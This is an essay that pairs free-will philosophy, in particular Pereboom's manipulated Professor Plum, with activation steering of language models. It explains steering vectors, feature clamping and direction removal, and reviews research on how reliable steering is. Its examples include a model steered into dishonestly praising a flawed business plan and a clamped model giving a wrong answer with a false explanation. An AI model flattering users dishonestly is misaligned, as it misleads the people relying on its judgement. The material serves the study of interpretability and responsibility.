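# Is an AI model responsible for what it does while its internal states are being steered?

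## What is the brain-manipulation case, and why compare a steered AI model with it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers to produce each piece. Engineers can change those numbers while the program is running. This is called steering. It can make a model flatter its user, sound gloomy, or turn every conversation to one topic, without anyone retraining it or asking it to in words.

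Philosophers of free will have argued over a similar case since the 1990s. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher at Cornell University, imagined neuroscientists altering Professor Plum's brain while he considers killing Ms White for his own advantage. Plum decides to kill her and does so. Pereboom thinks Plum is not morally responsible for the decision, even though he reasoned his way to it and wanted what he chose.

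Plum's neuroscientists and an engineer who steers a model both act directly on the internal states that are producing a decision, while it is being produced. This differs from two familiar ways of getting people to do something. One is to give them arguments, orders or threats and let them decide how to respond, and the other is to raise them to be the sort of people who do such things. For a language model, the rough counterparts are the prompt (the text a user gives it) and training. The similarity between steering and what the neuroscientists do is the reason for the comparison, and it raises the question of whether a model would be responsible for a steered act, meaning an output or action that it produces while steering is on, or because of steering that was on earlier.

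### Responsibility, determinism and the four conditions

A faulty valve can be responsible for a flood in the weak sense that it caused the flood, but nobody thinks the valve deserves blame. The free will debate concerns a stronger sense of responsibility, which Pereboom calls basic desert. Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that an agent is morally responsible in this sense when an action is hers in such a way that she would deserve blame if she understood that it was wrong, and praise if she understood that it was morally exemplary. The desert is "basic" because she deserves the blame or praise just for having performed the action with that understanding. Blaming a careless surgeon only to make other surgeons careful doesn't rely on basic desert.

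The question about steering concerns responsibility in the basic-desert sense. Pereboom thinks nobody is ever responsible in that sense, but he keeps a forward-looking kind of responsibility, in which people ask a wrongdoer why he did it and press him to change, to protect potential victims, repair relationships and improve his character. A company might likewise have good reasons to correct a misbehaving model or take it out of service, whether or not the model deserved anything.

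According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most theorists think responsibility requires at least that the agent has the right sort of control over what she does and knows certain things, such as what she is doing and which moral reasons bear on it. In manipulation cases, the agent is usually assumed to have the knowledge, and the question is whether she has the control. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) points out that these cases are also about direct responsibility. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car may still be to blame for the crash, but only indirectly, because he is to blame for drinking. Plum did nothing to cause the neuroscientists to manipulate him.

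The background to this discussion is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely or is responsible for what they do. Compatibilists hold that people can still be free and responsible, and most of them defend this by specifying what kind of connection between an agent's psychology and her action is enough. They say that if the action comes from her own mind in the right way, it doesn't matter that earlier events determined what her mind would be like.

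Pereboom picks out four such proposals. The first, which goes back to David Hume, requires that the action come from the agent's own character and that no irresistible desire force him to do it. Harry Frankfurt requires that the agent want to be moved by the desire he acts on, unlike an addict who hates the craving he gives in to. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require that the decision come from a reasons-responsive process, meaning it recognises reasons and would have led to a different choice had some of them been different. R. Jay Wallace requires that the agent have a general ability to grasp moral reasons and to regulate his conduct by them.

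Accounts of the argument differ in how they count these conditions (some split Hume's in two) and in what they take each to establish. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) treats each as a separate proposal about what suffices for free action. In *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, Demetriou (2010) stresses that Pereboom expects them to suffice only given further, uncontroversial conditions about agency, knowledge and circumstance. These differences matter little, because Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets all four conditions and the background conditions as well.

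### Professor Plum in 2001 and in 2014

Matheson's *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (2015) reprints the 2001 version of the case. In it, neuroscientists created Plum, who is as much like an ordinary human being as that origin allows, and they control him with radio-like technology. When they act on him, they directly produce his every state from moment to moment. For example, they push a series of buttons just before he begins to reason, which makes his reasoning rationally egoistic, meaning that it aims at his own advantage.

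Pereboom then makes sure that this Plum passes each test. The neuroscientists give him no irresistible desire. He acts in character, though oddly this is because they have often made him egoistic before. He wants to act on his desire to kill Ms White. He would have reasoned to a different choice in some situations where the egoistic reasons were different, and he typically lets moral reasons govern him when the egoistic ones are weak. Matheson calls this arrangement "sporadic continuous manipulation". The neuroscientists don't always manipulate Plum, but when they do, they manipulate him at every moment.

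Fischer, Alfred Mele, Lynne Rudder Baker and later Demetriou objected to the words "every state", doubting that a man under such control is an agent at all. If he is not an agent, his lack of responsibility is no guide to whether anyone else is responsible. Pereboom changed the case. He writes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that a working version must leave Plum recognisably an agent while making it plausible that he is not responsible. Constant manipulation makes it plausible that Plum is not responsible, but at the expense of his agency.

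So Pereboom looked for an outside influence that everybody already regards as harmless to agency, and there are many. Bad news about things beyond their control, such as their team losing a game, tends to make people behave badly, and a foul smell can make them judge others more harshly. We can imagine a similar temporary influence that affects selfishness in particular and that somebody else can switch on. We can call the device that does this an "ego button". For this idea, Pereboom cites a 2010 work by Seth Shabo, another philosopher of free will.

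The Plum of 2014 has no laboratory origin. The neuroscientists have the power to manipulate him at any time, but on this occasion they press one button, just before he starts to reason. The press puts his brain into a state that amounts to a strongly egoistic process of reasoning, and they know that this process will lead deterministically to the decision to kill White. Without the button he would not have killed her, because his reasoning would not have been egoistic enough. The egoism is nonetheless familiar to him. He is frequently egoistic and sometimes strongly so, although moral reasons do prevail with him on occasion, especially when little is at stake for himself. As before, the desire is resistible, he wants to act on it, and his reasoning would have gone differently in certain situations where his reasons were different. (A later wording, which De Marco and Cyr quote, replaces the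 radio with remote optogenetic stimulation, a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light.)

Fischer worried that readers would still picture Plum as overpowered. Pereboom answered by quantifying the egoism. He supposes that it comes in "egoistic strength units", and that the neuroscientists calculate that 15 units is the least that will guarantee the murder in exactly these circumstances. Units are expensive, so they induce only 15. If Plum had just heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, or that his salary was going up by more than he expected, the murder would have required 16 units, and with only 15 he would have let White live.

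Eddy Nahmias raised a second worry. People tend to imagine that the manipulators are intent on getting their way and would have added more units if Plum's conscience had resisted more strongly, whereas in ordinary life nobody stands ready to do that. This assumption alone might explain why Plum seems not to be responsible. Pereboom responds by limiting the equipment so that it cannot deliver more than 15 units, and by giving the neuroscientists no other way to produce the decision. He thinks Plum is still not responsible, because the neuroscientists correctly worked out what would guarantee the murder and supplied exactly that.

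The intuition that the manipulated man isn't responsible may not survive this change for everyone. A man who received a single nudge towards a vice he already had is harder to excuse than one whose every thought is produced by somebody else. Matheson thinks the change was unnecessary and significantly weakened Pereboom's argument. Pereboom hopes people will share his intuition about the case, but he doesn't call them irrational if they don't. The 2014 version is still more useful for thinking about steering, because much of what engineers do to models is a limited push to a tendency that is already present.

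Case 1 is the first case in the four-case argument. In all four cases, Plum commits the same murder after the same kind of reasoning. In Case 2, the neuroscientists only program him at the start of his life. In Case 3, his community raises him to be selfish, and in Case 4 he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. If Plum is not responsible in Case 1, and no difference between one case and the next could justify a new verdict, then he is not responsible in Case 4 either, and compatibilism is false.

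### Hard-line and soft-line replies

De Marco and Cyr reduce arguments of this type to two premises: the manipulated agent is not responsible, and there is no difference relevant to responsibility between him and an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. A compatibilist has to reject at least one of these premises, and philosophers classify the replies by which one they reject.

A hard-line reply rejects the claim that the manipulated agent, Plum, is not responsible. It holds that he is responsible, or at least that nobody has shown otherwise. A soft-line reply accepts that Plum is not responsible but denies that he is just like ordinary determined agents. On this view, he lacks something they have, and that lack explains why he is not responsible. The labels come from Michael McKenna, who favours the hard line. A philosopher can take different lines on different cases. Fischer, as Pereboom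 reads him, takes the soft line on Case 1 and the hard line on Case 2, in which the neuroscientists manipulate Plum only at the beginning of his life.

Hard-liners have to accept that a man may deserve blame for a murder that other people caused by pressing a button. Soft-liners have to say what the victim of manipulation lacks that responsibility requires, and their opponents can then try to construct a new case in which the victim has it.

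One attempt of this second kind is the suggestion, which Matheson traces to William Lycan, that the relevant difference may be that Plum is another person's puppet and ordinary people are not. Pereboom answers by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence spontaneously, without a designer, and does to Plum's brain exactly what they did. De Marco and Cyr describe a similar case in which a freak electromagnetic storm transforms the values of a kind woman named Natalie while she sleeps. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Readers who still think Natalie is not responsible cannot be reacting to a manipulator, since there is none.

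The same swap is easy to make with a language model. Whether a malicious operator chose the steering or an automated script applied it with nobody watching, the numbers inside the model would be the same. Judging by the cases of the storm and the spontaneous machine, who did the steering matters much less to what the model deserves than to what the people involved deserve.

### Tokens, layers, weights and activations

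Comparing Plum with a model requires a rough idea of what there is inside a model to manipulate. A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer adjusts the list, partly based on the lists for earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ depending on whether "river" or "loan" came before it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token, usually with some randomness that favours tokens with higher scores, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

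The weights are the numbers that govern these adjustments. A large model has billions of them, set by training, and they ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Activations depend on both the weights and the text, and the model computes them afresh on every run. The weights are loosely like the standing connections in Plum's brain, which his whole history has shaped, and the activations are like what his brain is doing at this moment.

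Training changes the model's weights. A prompt affects the activations only through text, which the model processes like any other text. Steering changes the activations directly and leaves the weights alone. In one common form, the engineer takes a steering vector, a fixed direction in the space of activations that makes some trait, topic or attitude stronger or weaker. The engineer multiplies this vector by a chosen number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the activations. Once the steering is off, a new conversation runs as it would have before.

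Steering a model resembles the 2014 case in several details. Plum's neuroscientists strengthen an egoism that he sometimes shows anyway, just as an engineer can strengthen a model's occasional tendency to flatter. Pereboom had to invent his units of egoism, but steering strength is a number that an engineer actually sets. If the engineer fixes that number in advance and does not raise it when the model's answer goes against the steering, the case also satisfies the limit that Pereboom introduced to address Nahmias's worry.

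Some steering also resembles the 2001 case, since it can act on every token of an answer. But adding something to a state at every moment is not the same as producing the state, so it would be hasty to treat every model under continuous steering like Plum, whose neuroscientists produce all his thinking.

The two cases also differ in how well the effect of the intervention can be known. Pereboom can only stipulate that Plum would have spared White without the button. With a model, anyone who has the weights can run the same prompt with and without the steering, keep the random choices fixed, and see what changes. However, the neuroscientists know that their button guarantees the murder, while an engineer often knows only that a vector makes certain outputs more likely.

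The randomness in picking tokens does not by itself make a steered model responsible for what it writes. It may look like a further difference from the brain-manipulation case, because it means that nothing strictly determines the output. But De Marco and Cyr report a variation on the standard cases in which the victim has a small chance of falling unconscious just before deciding. The manipulation then no longer determines the decision, yet when the victim does go through with it, he still seems not to be responsible.

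### The question in conditional form

Many people deny that any present AI model is a moral agent. If they are right, it may seem pointless to ask whether steering removes a model's responsibility, because the model had none to begin with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry uses a fairly simple artificial agent that plays Atari games to consider what such an agent might lack for moral responsibility. The program adjusts its behaviour flexibly to reach its goal, which is widely held to be the core of control, and it has a kind of information about what its moves will do. Yet nobody would praise it for saving the Earth's cities in Space Invaders. The entry suggests several things that the program lacks and human adults have: long-term projects and a range of things they care about, a sense of right and wrong, consciousness, and some control over their own aims. But it cautions that if controlling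 one's aims means having chosen them on the basis of values that one also chose, and so on without end, then no human has that control either.

A language model differs greatly from an Atari player, and which of these gaps remain in its case is debatable. We can ask about steering without closing them. For the sake of argument, we can assume that some model would be responsible for a certain act if it performed the act unsteered, and then ask whether steering would remove or reduce that responsibility. Readers who find this assumption absurd for every existing model can imagine a more capable future one.

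Asking the question this way also keeps determinism from settling it in advance. If Pereboom's argument fully succeeds, an unsteered model whose outputs follow from earlier causes is no more responsible than the ordinary man of Case 4, so it has no responsibility for steering to remove. If the most uncompromising hard-liners are right, steering doesn't reduce responsibility either, provided that the steered model still meets the compatibilist conditions. Steering makes a difference only if something that matters to responsibility is present in the unsteered model and is missing or weaker while somebody is changing its activations.

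## How do engineers change a model's internal states while it runs?

Engineers usually steer a model by adding something to its activations, holding one part of them at a chosen value, or removing one part. The type of edit determines whether steering removes anything the model had computed. Each edit can be written as one line of algebra, which shows how much of the model's original computation reaches the later layers.

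All three edits depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) takes as its starting point. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. The hypothesis is that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in this space. If there is a direction for cheerfulness, moving the point along it should make the model's text more cheerful.

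A made-up model whose activations have only two numbers can show how the edits differ. The first number measures how formal a text is, and the second measures how closely it concerns weddings. When the model reads a question about income tax, its activations are (3, 1). For a question about choosing a cake for a large party, they are (3, 6), because large parties with cakes are often weddings.

### Adding a steering vector

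An engineer who wants to push a model towards weddings first has to find the direction. She collects two sets of prompts, one about weddings and one about other things, runs the model on all of them and records its activations at one layer. She then averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average over the wedding prompts) − (average over the other prompts)

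Anything the two sets have in common, such as being short English sentences, largely cancels out. What remains is the steering vector, v. Engineers often rescale it to a length of 1, so that they can set the size of the push separately. When the model later works on a new prompt, the engineer changes its activations like this:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. A negative strength pushes the model away from weddings.

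In the two-number model, v is (0, 1). With a strength of 4, the engineer adds (0, 4) to whatever the model computes, so the tax question's (3, 1) becomes (3, 5) and the cake question's (3, 6) becomes (3, 10). The two states are still 5 apart, as they were before the edit, so what the later layers receive still depends on how the model processed the question.

However, the gap between the two states may not affect what the model writes. Suppose the later layers make the model write about weddings whenever the second number is above 8. With a strength of 4, the model mentions weddings when answering the cake question but not the tax question. With a strength of 20, the states become (3, 21) and (3, 26), and both answers mention weddings. The gap is still 5, but it no longer affects the answers.

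Turner and colleagues introduced a simple version of this method, called activation addition, in 2023, and later expanded their paper as *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025). Researchers had already made generated faces smile by shifting an image model's internal states along a "smile" direction, and others had steered text with vectors that each required a separate optimisation. Activation addition needs no optimisation and uses a single pair of prompts instead of two sets.

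In one example, the two prompts are the words "Love" and "Hate". Without steering, the model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but adding the love-minus-hate vector made it continue with a declaration of love. Subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for the word "weddings" gave another vector. On GPT-2-XL, a small model with 1.5 billion weights, this vector raised the share of continuations about weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent when added at the layer where it worked best.

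### Clamping a feature

Subtracting averages finds a direction only for a trait that the engineer already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing the traits beforehand. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. The encoder reads an activation and gives each of a very large number of features a value:

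fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The expression wᵢ·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The numbers in wᵢ and bᵢ come from training, and any result below zero counts as zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from those values, using one direction, dᵢ, for each feature:

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many features at once, so it represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts in which its value is high. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the features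 accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

Feature clamping means fixing one of these values at a number, c, that the engineer chooses. The activation changes by the difference between her value and the model's:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

Everything else stays the same, including the part the autoencoder failed to capture. This formula is similar to the one for a steering vector, but the size of the push now depends on what the model computed. It is the difference between the clamped value and the model's own value. If the engineer clamps the second number of the two-number model at 10, she adds 9 to the tax question's state and 4 to the cake question's. Both states become (3, 10), so the later layers get no information about which question had more to do with weddings.

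The clamp doesn't have to be high to have this effect. If the engineer sets it at 6, the state for the cake question is still (3, 6), as it would have been without her. But it would also have been (3, 6) if the model had computed 2 or 9 instead of 6.

The best-known case of clamping is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration that ran for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic turned up the value of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into most of its replies. When users asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it tended to reply that it looked like the bridge. Anthropic stressed that nobody had told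 the model in words to play a part or retrained it.

Anthropic's page does not give the value used in the demonstration, but in the research behind it, the model began to describe itself as the bridge when researchers clamped the feature at ten times its highest normal value. Another experiment in the same research better shows how much a clamp can affect a model's reasoning. One feature was active when a piece of computer code performed addition. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers, asked what it would return for 1 and 2, and clamped the addition feature at five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs, so both its answer and its explanation matched the altered state.

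Instead of clamping a feature found this way, engineers can add a fixed amount of its direction, dᵢ, as with any steering vector. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, did this in its main tests. Steering "with a feature" can therefore mean either adding to the model's own value, which still counts, or replacing it, so that it no longer does.

### Removing a direction

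The third kind of edit takes something out. Given a direction v of length 1, the product v·h measures how far the activation extends along it. The engineer subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

In the two-number model, the tax question's state extends 1 unit in the wedding direction and the cake question's extends 6. After removal, both states are (3, 0). They still encode how formal each question is, but at this layer the wedding direction no longer encodes whether the question is about weddings.

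Removal gives the same result here as a clamp at zero, whatever value the model computed, including a negative one. If a writer insisted that a text was not about weddings and the model computed (3, −4), removal would turn that into (3, 0). With a real sparse autoencoder, the two edits can give different results, because the value the encoder assigns to a feature is not simply how far the activation extends along the feature's direction. Setting the feature to zero removes only what the encoder detected.

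Removing a trait is different from pushing a model towards the opposite trait. An engineer who wanted a model to avoid weddings could add the wedding vector with a negative strength, which might produce something like a reluctance to mention them. Removing the direction would only make the model less sensitive to the topic.

### From two numbers to thousands

Real activations are much longer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. The direction for a trait usually involves many of these numbers, so engineers cannot find a single "wedding number" to change.

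Clamping or removing one direction fixes a smaller share of the state when the list of numbers is longer. In the two-number model, clamping the second number fixes half of the state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a clamp would fix one direction out of 4,096, and the model would still compute the rest from the prompt. Golden Gate Claude's answer about the ten dollars was odd, but it did suggest a way to spend them.

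The later layers may also amplify or dampen an edit, and they can draw on the states for earlier tokens, some of which the engineer may have left alone. If traces of the wedding topic survive there, or in some other direction, a later layer may recover part of what she removed. So the claim that the model's own value "no longer makes a difference" after a clamp is strictly true only of one direction, at one layer, for the tokens she edited.

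Directions can also overlap. Templeton and colleagues assume that networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Pushing the state along one of them then also moves it slightly along many others. The engineer could change weddings without changing formality in the two-number model, but in a real model she can expect to change many other features slightly as well.

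### Which layer, which tokens and how much

An engineer who has found a direction must still choose, among other things, which layer to steer. The usual advice is to pick a middle layer, where the model already represents what the text is about but has not yet fixed its prediction of the next token, but the best layer varies a great deal. The wedding vector of Turner and colleagues worked even at the first layer of GPT-2-XL, worked best at layer 6, and became less effective at later layers. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of two Gemma models from Google, and in both models adding a difference-in-means vector scored roughly twice as well at the earlier layer.

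She also has to decide which tokens' states to edit. Activation addition changes only the states at the beginning of the prompt, but this affects the rest of the text because the model uses those early states when it processes later tokens. This resembles the single press of the button in the 2014 version of Case 1. Other methods add the vector at every token, including those the model has just written, so the steering continues throughout the answer unless she has set it to switch on only under some condition.

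The effect of steering depends on its strength. A very weak push usually changes nothing a reader could notice, because it shifts the scores of the possible next tokens only a little and the same token still ranks first. As the strength increases, the trait begins to show. If it increases too far, the text becomes repetitive, unrelated to the question or incoherent.

Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off. With every steering method they tried, the answers followed the user's instructions less well as they increased the strength. At the earlier layers, even the target concept became more prominent at first and then faded, presumably because an incoherent answer doesn't express anything clearly.

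The same value of α can also have very different effects in different models. Adding a vector of length 2 is a large change if activations typically have a length of 5, and a tiny one if they typically have a length of 200. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the layer in question, so a strength of 0.20 means adding a vector one-fifth as long as a typical activation. Describing steering as "weak" or "strong" requires some measure of this kind.

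### Steering a model's moral judgements

Yu and colleagues steered traits that are closer to Plum's egoism than weddings and bridges are. They used moral foundations theory from psychology, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they assembled more than 200 one-sentence scenes. A scene for care might describe a teenager laughing at a stranger struggling with their groceries. Another set described people who break social conventions without doing anything immoral. A language model wrote many of the scenes by extending a published collection, and human raters judged the new ones about as wrong as the originals. To make the steering vector for a foundation, they subtracted the average activation for the unconventional scenes from the average for that foundation's scenes.

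Yu and colleagues steered 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The models came in seven pairs, each with one version that had only its initial training on text and one trained further to follow instructions. Each model was given a standard moral questionnaire with a five-point scale while the researchers added a vector at one layer, on the last token of the prompt. They calculated the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five ratings, rather than having it write an answer. This allowed them to detect shifts far too small to change which rating the model would choose.

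They used seven strengths from −0.20 to +0.20, including zero. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with the strength. Positive strengths made the model's answers give the foundation more weight, and negative strengths less. In this respect, the strength worked much like Pereboom's units of egoism.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks, though, because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest response among those that passed their test. A combination therefore counted as a success if a single layer, out of perhaps several dozen, responded in the right direction and in a nearly straight line. Small pushes to a smooth system tend to have nearly proportional effects anyway. The chosen layers also differed widely, with layer 3 chosen in one model with about 7 billion weights and layer 31 in another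 of similar size.

The effects were also modest. For the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope was 1.42, which means the strongest push moved the model's ratings by about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale. Some moral foundations responded much more than others. In the same model, a push of a given size changed the ratings for care almost six times as much as those for authority.

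Yu and colleagues then steered with features. For each foundation, they combined the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose directions were most similar to the foundation's vector into one direction. They added this direction to the models' activations instead of clamping the features, so the models' own activations still contributed. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and foundation, across four models, the ratings responded more steeply to the features than to the original vector. We would expect the two to push in the same direction, since the features were picked for their similarity to that vector. It is more surprising that ten features, out of tens of thousands or more, were enough to match or exceed its effect.

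Steering models towards one moral concern also changed their answers on other subjects. The researchers made a vector pointing from authority towards care and gave the steered models a separate questionnaire about personal values. Psychological theory predicts that people who care more about harm and less about authority will also value tradition and conformity less and the welfare of others more. Across six measures and 14 models, the shift went in the predicted direction 76 per cent of the time. Some of the six measures are averages of others, so this is somewhat less evidence than it appears to be. On a single question about political views, the shift matched the prediction in only 4 of the 14 models.

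These results don't show what a steered model would do in a conversation, let alone as an agent. Shifting the probabilities of five ratings is very different from changing a decision. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only questionnaire-style tasks.

### How reliable steering is, and what else it changes

Engineers can seldom predict the effect of an intervention as surely as Pereboom's neuroscientists can. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier work in which vectors had the intended effect on average, but no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Some traits hardly responded to steering. These findings are compatible with the smooth lines that Yu and colleagues found, because each of their scores averaged several questionnaire items, and an average can rise smoothly while individual answers move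 in different directions.

Braun studied why some traits are easier to steer than others. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat, a fairly old model, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Subtracting the model's activation for one answer from its activation for the other gives a difference for each question, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that steering worked more reliably when the differences pointed in similar directions.

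The two-number model shows why. If one pair of examples gives a difference of (0, 4) and another gives (4, 0), their average is (2, 2). Adding this vector pushes the model equally towards formality and weddings, which matches neither pair's difference. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were further apart and overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when no single straight direction captures how the model represents the trait.

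A trait can also have more than one vector. Braun built vectors for the same traits from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well.

This unreliability matters when someone asks whether steering is to blame for what a model did. A vector that makes a kind of bad behaviour more common overall may have had no effect on the run in question, or may even have made the behaviour less likely. Running the same prompt again without the vector gives better evidence about that run than the vector's average effect does.

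In many tests, steering also works less well than asking for the same thing in the prompt. Wu and colleagues steered two small Gemma models towards each of 500 concepts while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluent they were. The researchers combined the three grades so that a zero on any of them made the total zero. Even with the best steering strength for each concept, adding a difference-in-means vector scored 0.24 on average, and adding a sparse-autoencoder feature scored 0.17. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89.

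Despite these low scores, a strong enough push will often get the concept into the answer. But the model then follows the instruction less well or writes less fluently, and either lowers the score heavily. The labels for the concepts also came from an automatic process that tends to miss abstract ideas, which probably lowered the scores for features in particular. Even so, the results suggest that steering doesn't give engineers full control over what a model does. In these models, asking for the concept in plain English usually worked better.

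Steering's side effects vary as much as its intended effects. Turner and colleagues report that activation addition hardly affected a model's answers to factual questions on unrelated subjects. But it made text less fluent in another test, where they used the love-minus-hate vector to make a Llama model's continuations of abusive message-board posts less toxic. The toxicity score fell only slightly, from 0.323 to 0.305, while a measure of how unnatural the text was rose from 19 to 48.

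Yu and colleagues gave 11 of their steered models 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. At steering strengths up to 0.20, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points. At 0.40, two of the models without instruction training lost around 5 points, while most of the instruction-trained models barely changed. One of those stable results means little because the model scored 26 per cent even without steering, about what it would get by guessing among four options. The same model accounted for both failures among the 70 combinations, so this way of reading its answers may not have suited it.

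In one case, steering with features lowered the exam score more than steering with the plain vector did. The instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B lost about 3.4 points at a strength of 0.20 with features, but at most 0.6 points when Yu and colleagues used the plain vector at the same strengths. Exam scores also don't measure many changes that matter more than a few lost points. Yu and colleagues did not comprehensively measure whether their moral steering made the models more biased or toxic, and they warn that such shifts could occur even when accuracy looks stable.

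## Is a steered output still the model's own act?

People are responsible for what they do, but some movements of a person's body are not things the person does. If a doctor taps a patient's knee and the patient's foot knocks over a vase, nobody blames the patient, because the kick was not his action. We don't need to ask whether the kick was in character or whether he could have responded to reasons against it.

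Some philosophers think Plum's decision to kill White is more like the kick than like an ordinary decision. If they are right, and a steered model is in the same position as Plum, then a steered act is not the model's own, and so the model is not responsible for it.

Suppose a woman asks a model to review her plan for a restaurant, and the plan is bad because she forgot to budget for rent. Without steering, the model usually points this out. When an engineer steers it towards flattery, it calls the plan excellent. We assume, as before, that an unsteered model would be responsible for such dishonest praise. Is the praise still the steered model's act?

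### Who controls Plum's states?

In the 2001 version of Case 1, the neuroscientists directly produce Plum's every state, but Plum also regulates his own behaviour. These claims are hard to combine because, as Demetriou points out, Plum can't regulate his behaviour unless his own states have some influence on what he does. Plum and the neuroscientists therefore seem to be competing for control of the same states, and we can't tell from the description who controls them.

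She argues that the four-case argument fails whether Plum or the neuroscientists control his thinking. If Plum does, the neuroscientists are harmless, and a compatibilist can take the hard line and call him responsible. If the neuroscientists do, Plum is not responsible, but he also fails the compatibilist conditions that require an agent to regulate himself. A compatibilist can then take the soft line and say that Plum differs from an ordinary man in a deterministic world, who meets those conditions. She calls this the causal control dilemma. To show that it can't be avoided, she goes through the ways Plum and the neuroscientists could both cause his thoughts.

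One possibility is overdetermination, where each of two causes would have been enough without the other, as when two lit matches land on the same pile of straw. On this reading, Plum's own states would have led him to murder White even if the neuroscientists had not intervened. Demetriou thinks this gives him enough control to be responsible. Something similar can happen with steering. If the model would have praised the restaurant plan anyway, running the same prompt without the vector will show that its own states were enough.

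McKenna suggested that the neuroscientists might instead work like a prosthesis, passing signals from one of Plum's states to the next, so that each state leads to the one it would have led to anyway. Plum's states would then still cause his later states, though indirectly. Similarly, engineers often split a large language model across several chips, with hardware copying activations from one chip to another, and people still attribute the answer to the model.

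The neuroscientists could also be an unfaithful go-between. They receive the signals from Plum's states but produce whatever states they like, so they decide what he thinks. It is easy to agree that this Plum is not responsible, because he doesn't regulate his behaviour at all. The soft-line reply is therefore available.

Finally, Plum and the neuroscientists could be joint causes, neither sufficient without the other. Demetriou assumes that Plum's creators built him to work by himself, so the neuroscientists would first have to weaken the influence of his states and then supply what was missing. If he still acts as he would have acted without them, he seems responsible. If they make him act differently, she thinks he loses the ability to regulate himself, because he would have done something else on his own.

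An output can still be the model's own act even if the model would have produced a different one without steering. A man who snaps at his children after a bad day at work might have been patient after a good one, but snapping at them is still something he does. Adding a steering vector is best understood similarly, with the vector and the model jointly causing the output.

### Suppressive manipulation

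Demetriou recognises that the dilemma does not rescue compatibilism by itself. Pereboom needs readers to feel that Plum is not responsible, so a fair reading of the case must be one on which Plum loses control. A defender of Pereboom could accept this and say that Plum lacks control because earlier causes determine his states. But earlier causes also determine the states of the ordinary man in Case 4.

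Demetriou replies that in Case 4 each of Plum's brain states causes the next, whereas in Case 1 the neuroscientists cause each state and none causes the next. Plum could still have exactly the same thoughts and feelings in the same order in both cases. In Case 1, his thoughts follow one another roughly as the frames do in a film of a falling glass. The frame showing the glass in mid-air comes just before the one showing it in pieces, but doesn't cause it.

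She calls this suppressive manipulation. The neuroscientists stop Plum's earlier states from causing his later ones, and cause the later ones themselves. She argues that he is not an agent while this goes on, however normal his experience may be. The neuroscientists would need to control only the part of his brain that carries out his reasoning, because reasoning is central to the kind of agency that responsibility requires.

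She therefore changes her mind about the faithful readings. Suppose the neuroscientists happen to give Plum exactly the states he would have had without them, but for their own reasons, and could just as easily have given him others. His states still do not cause anything. Plum is an agent only if his states cause the neuroscientists to press the buttons they press, even when their choices match what he would have thought.

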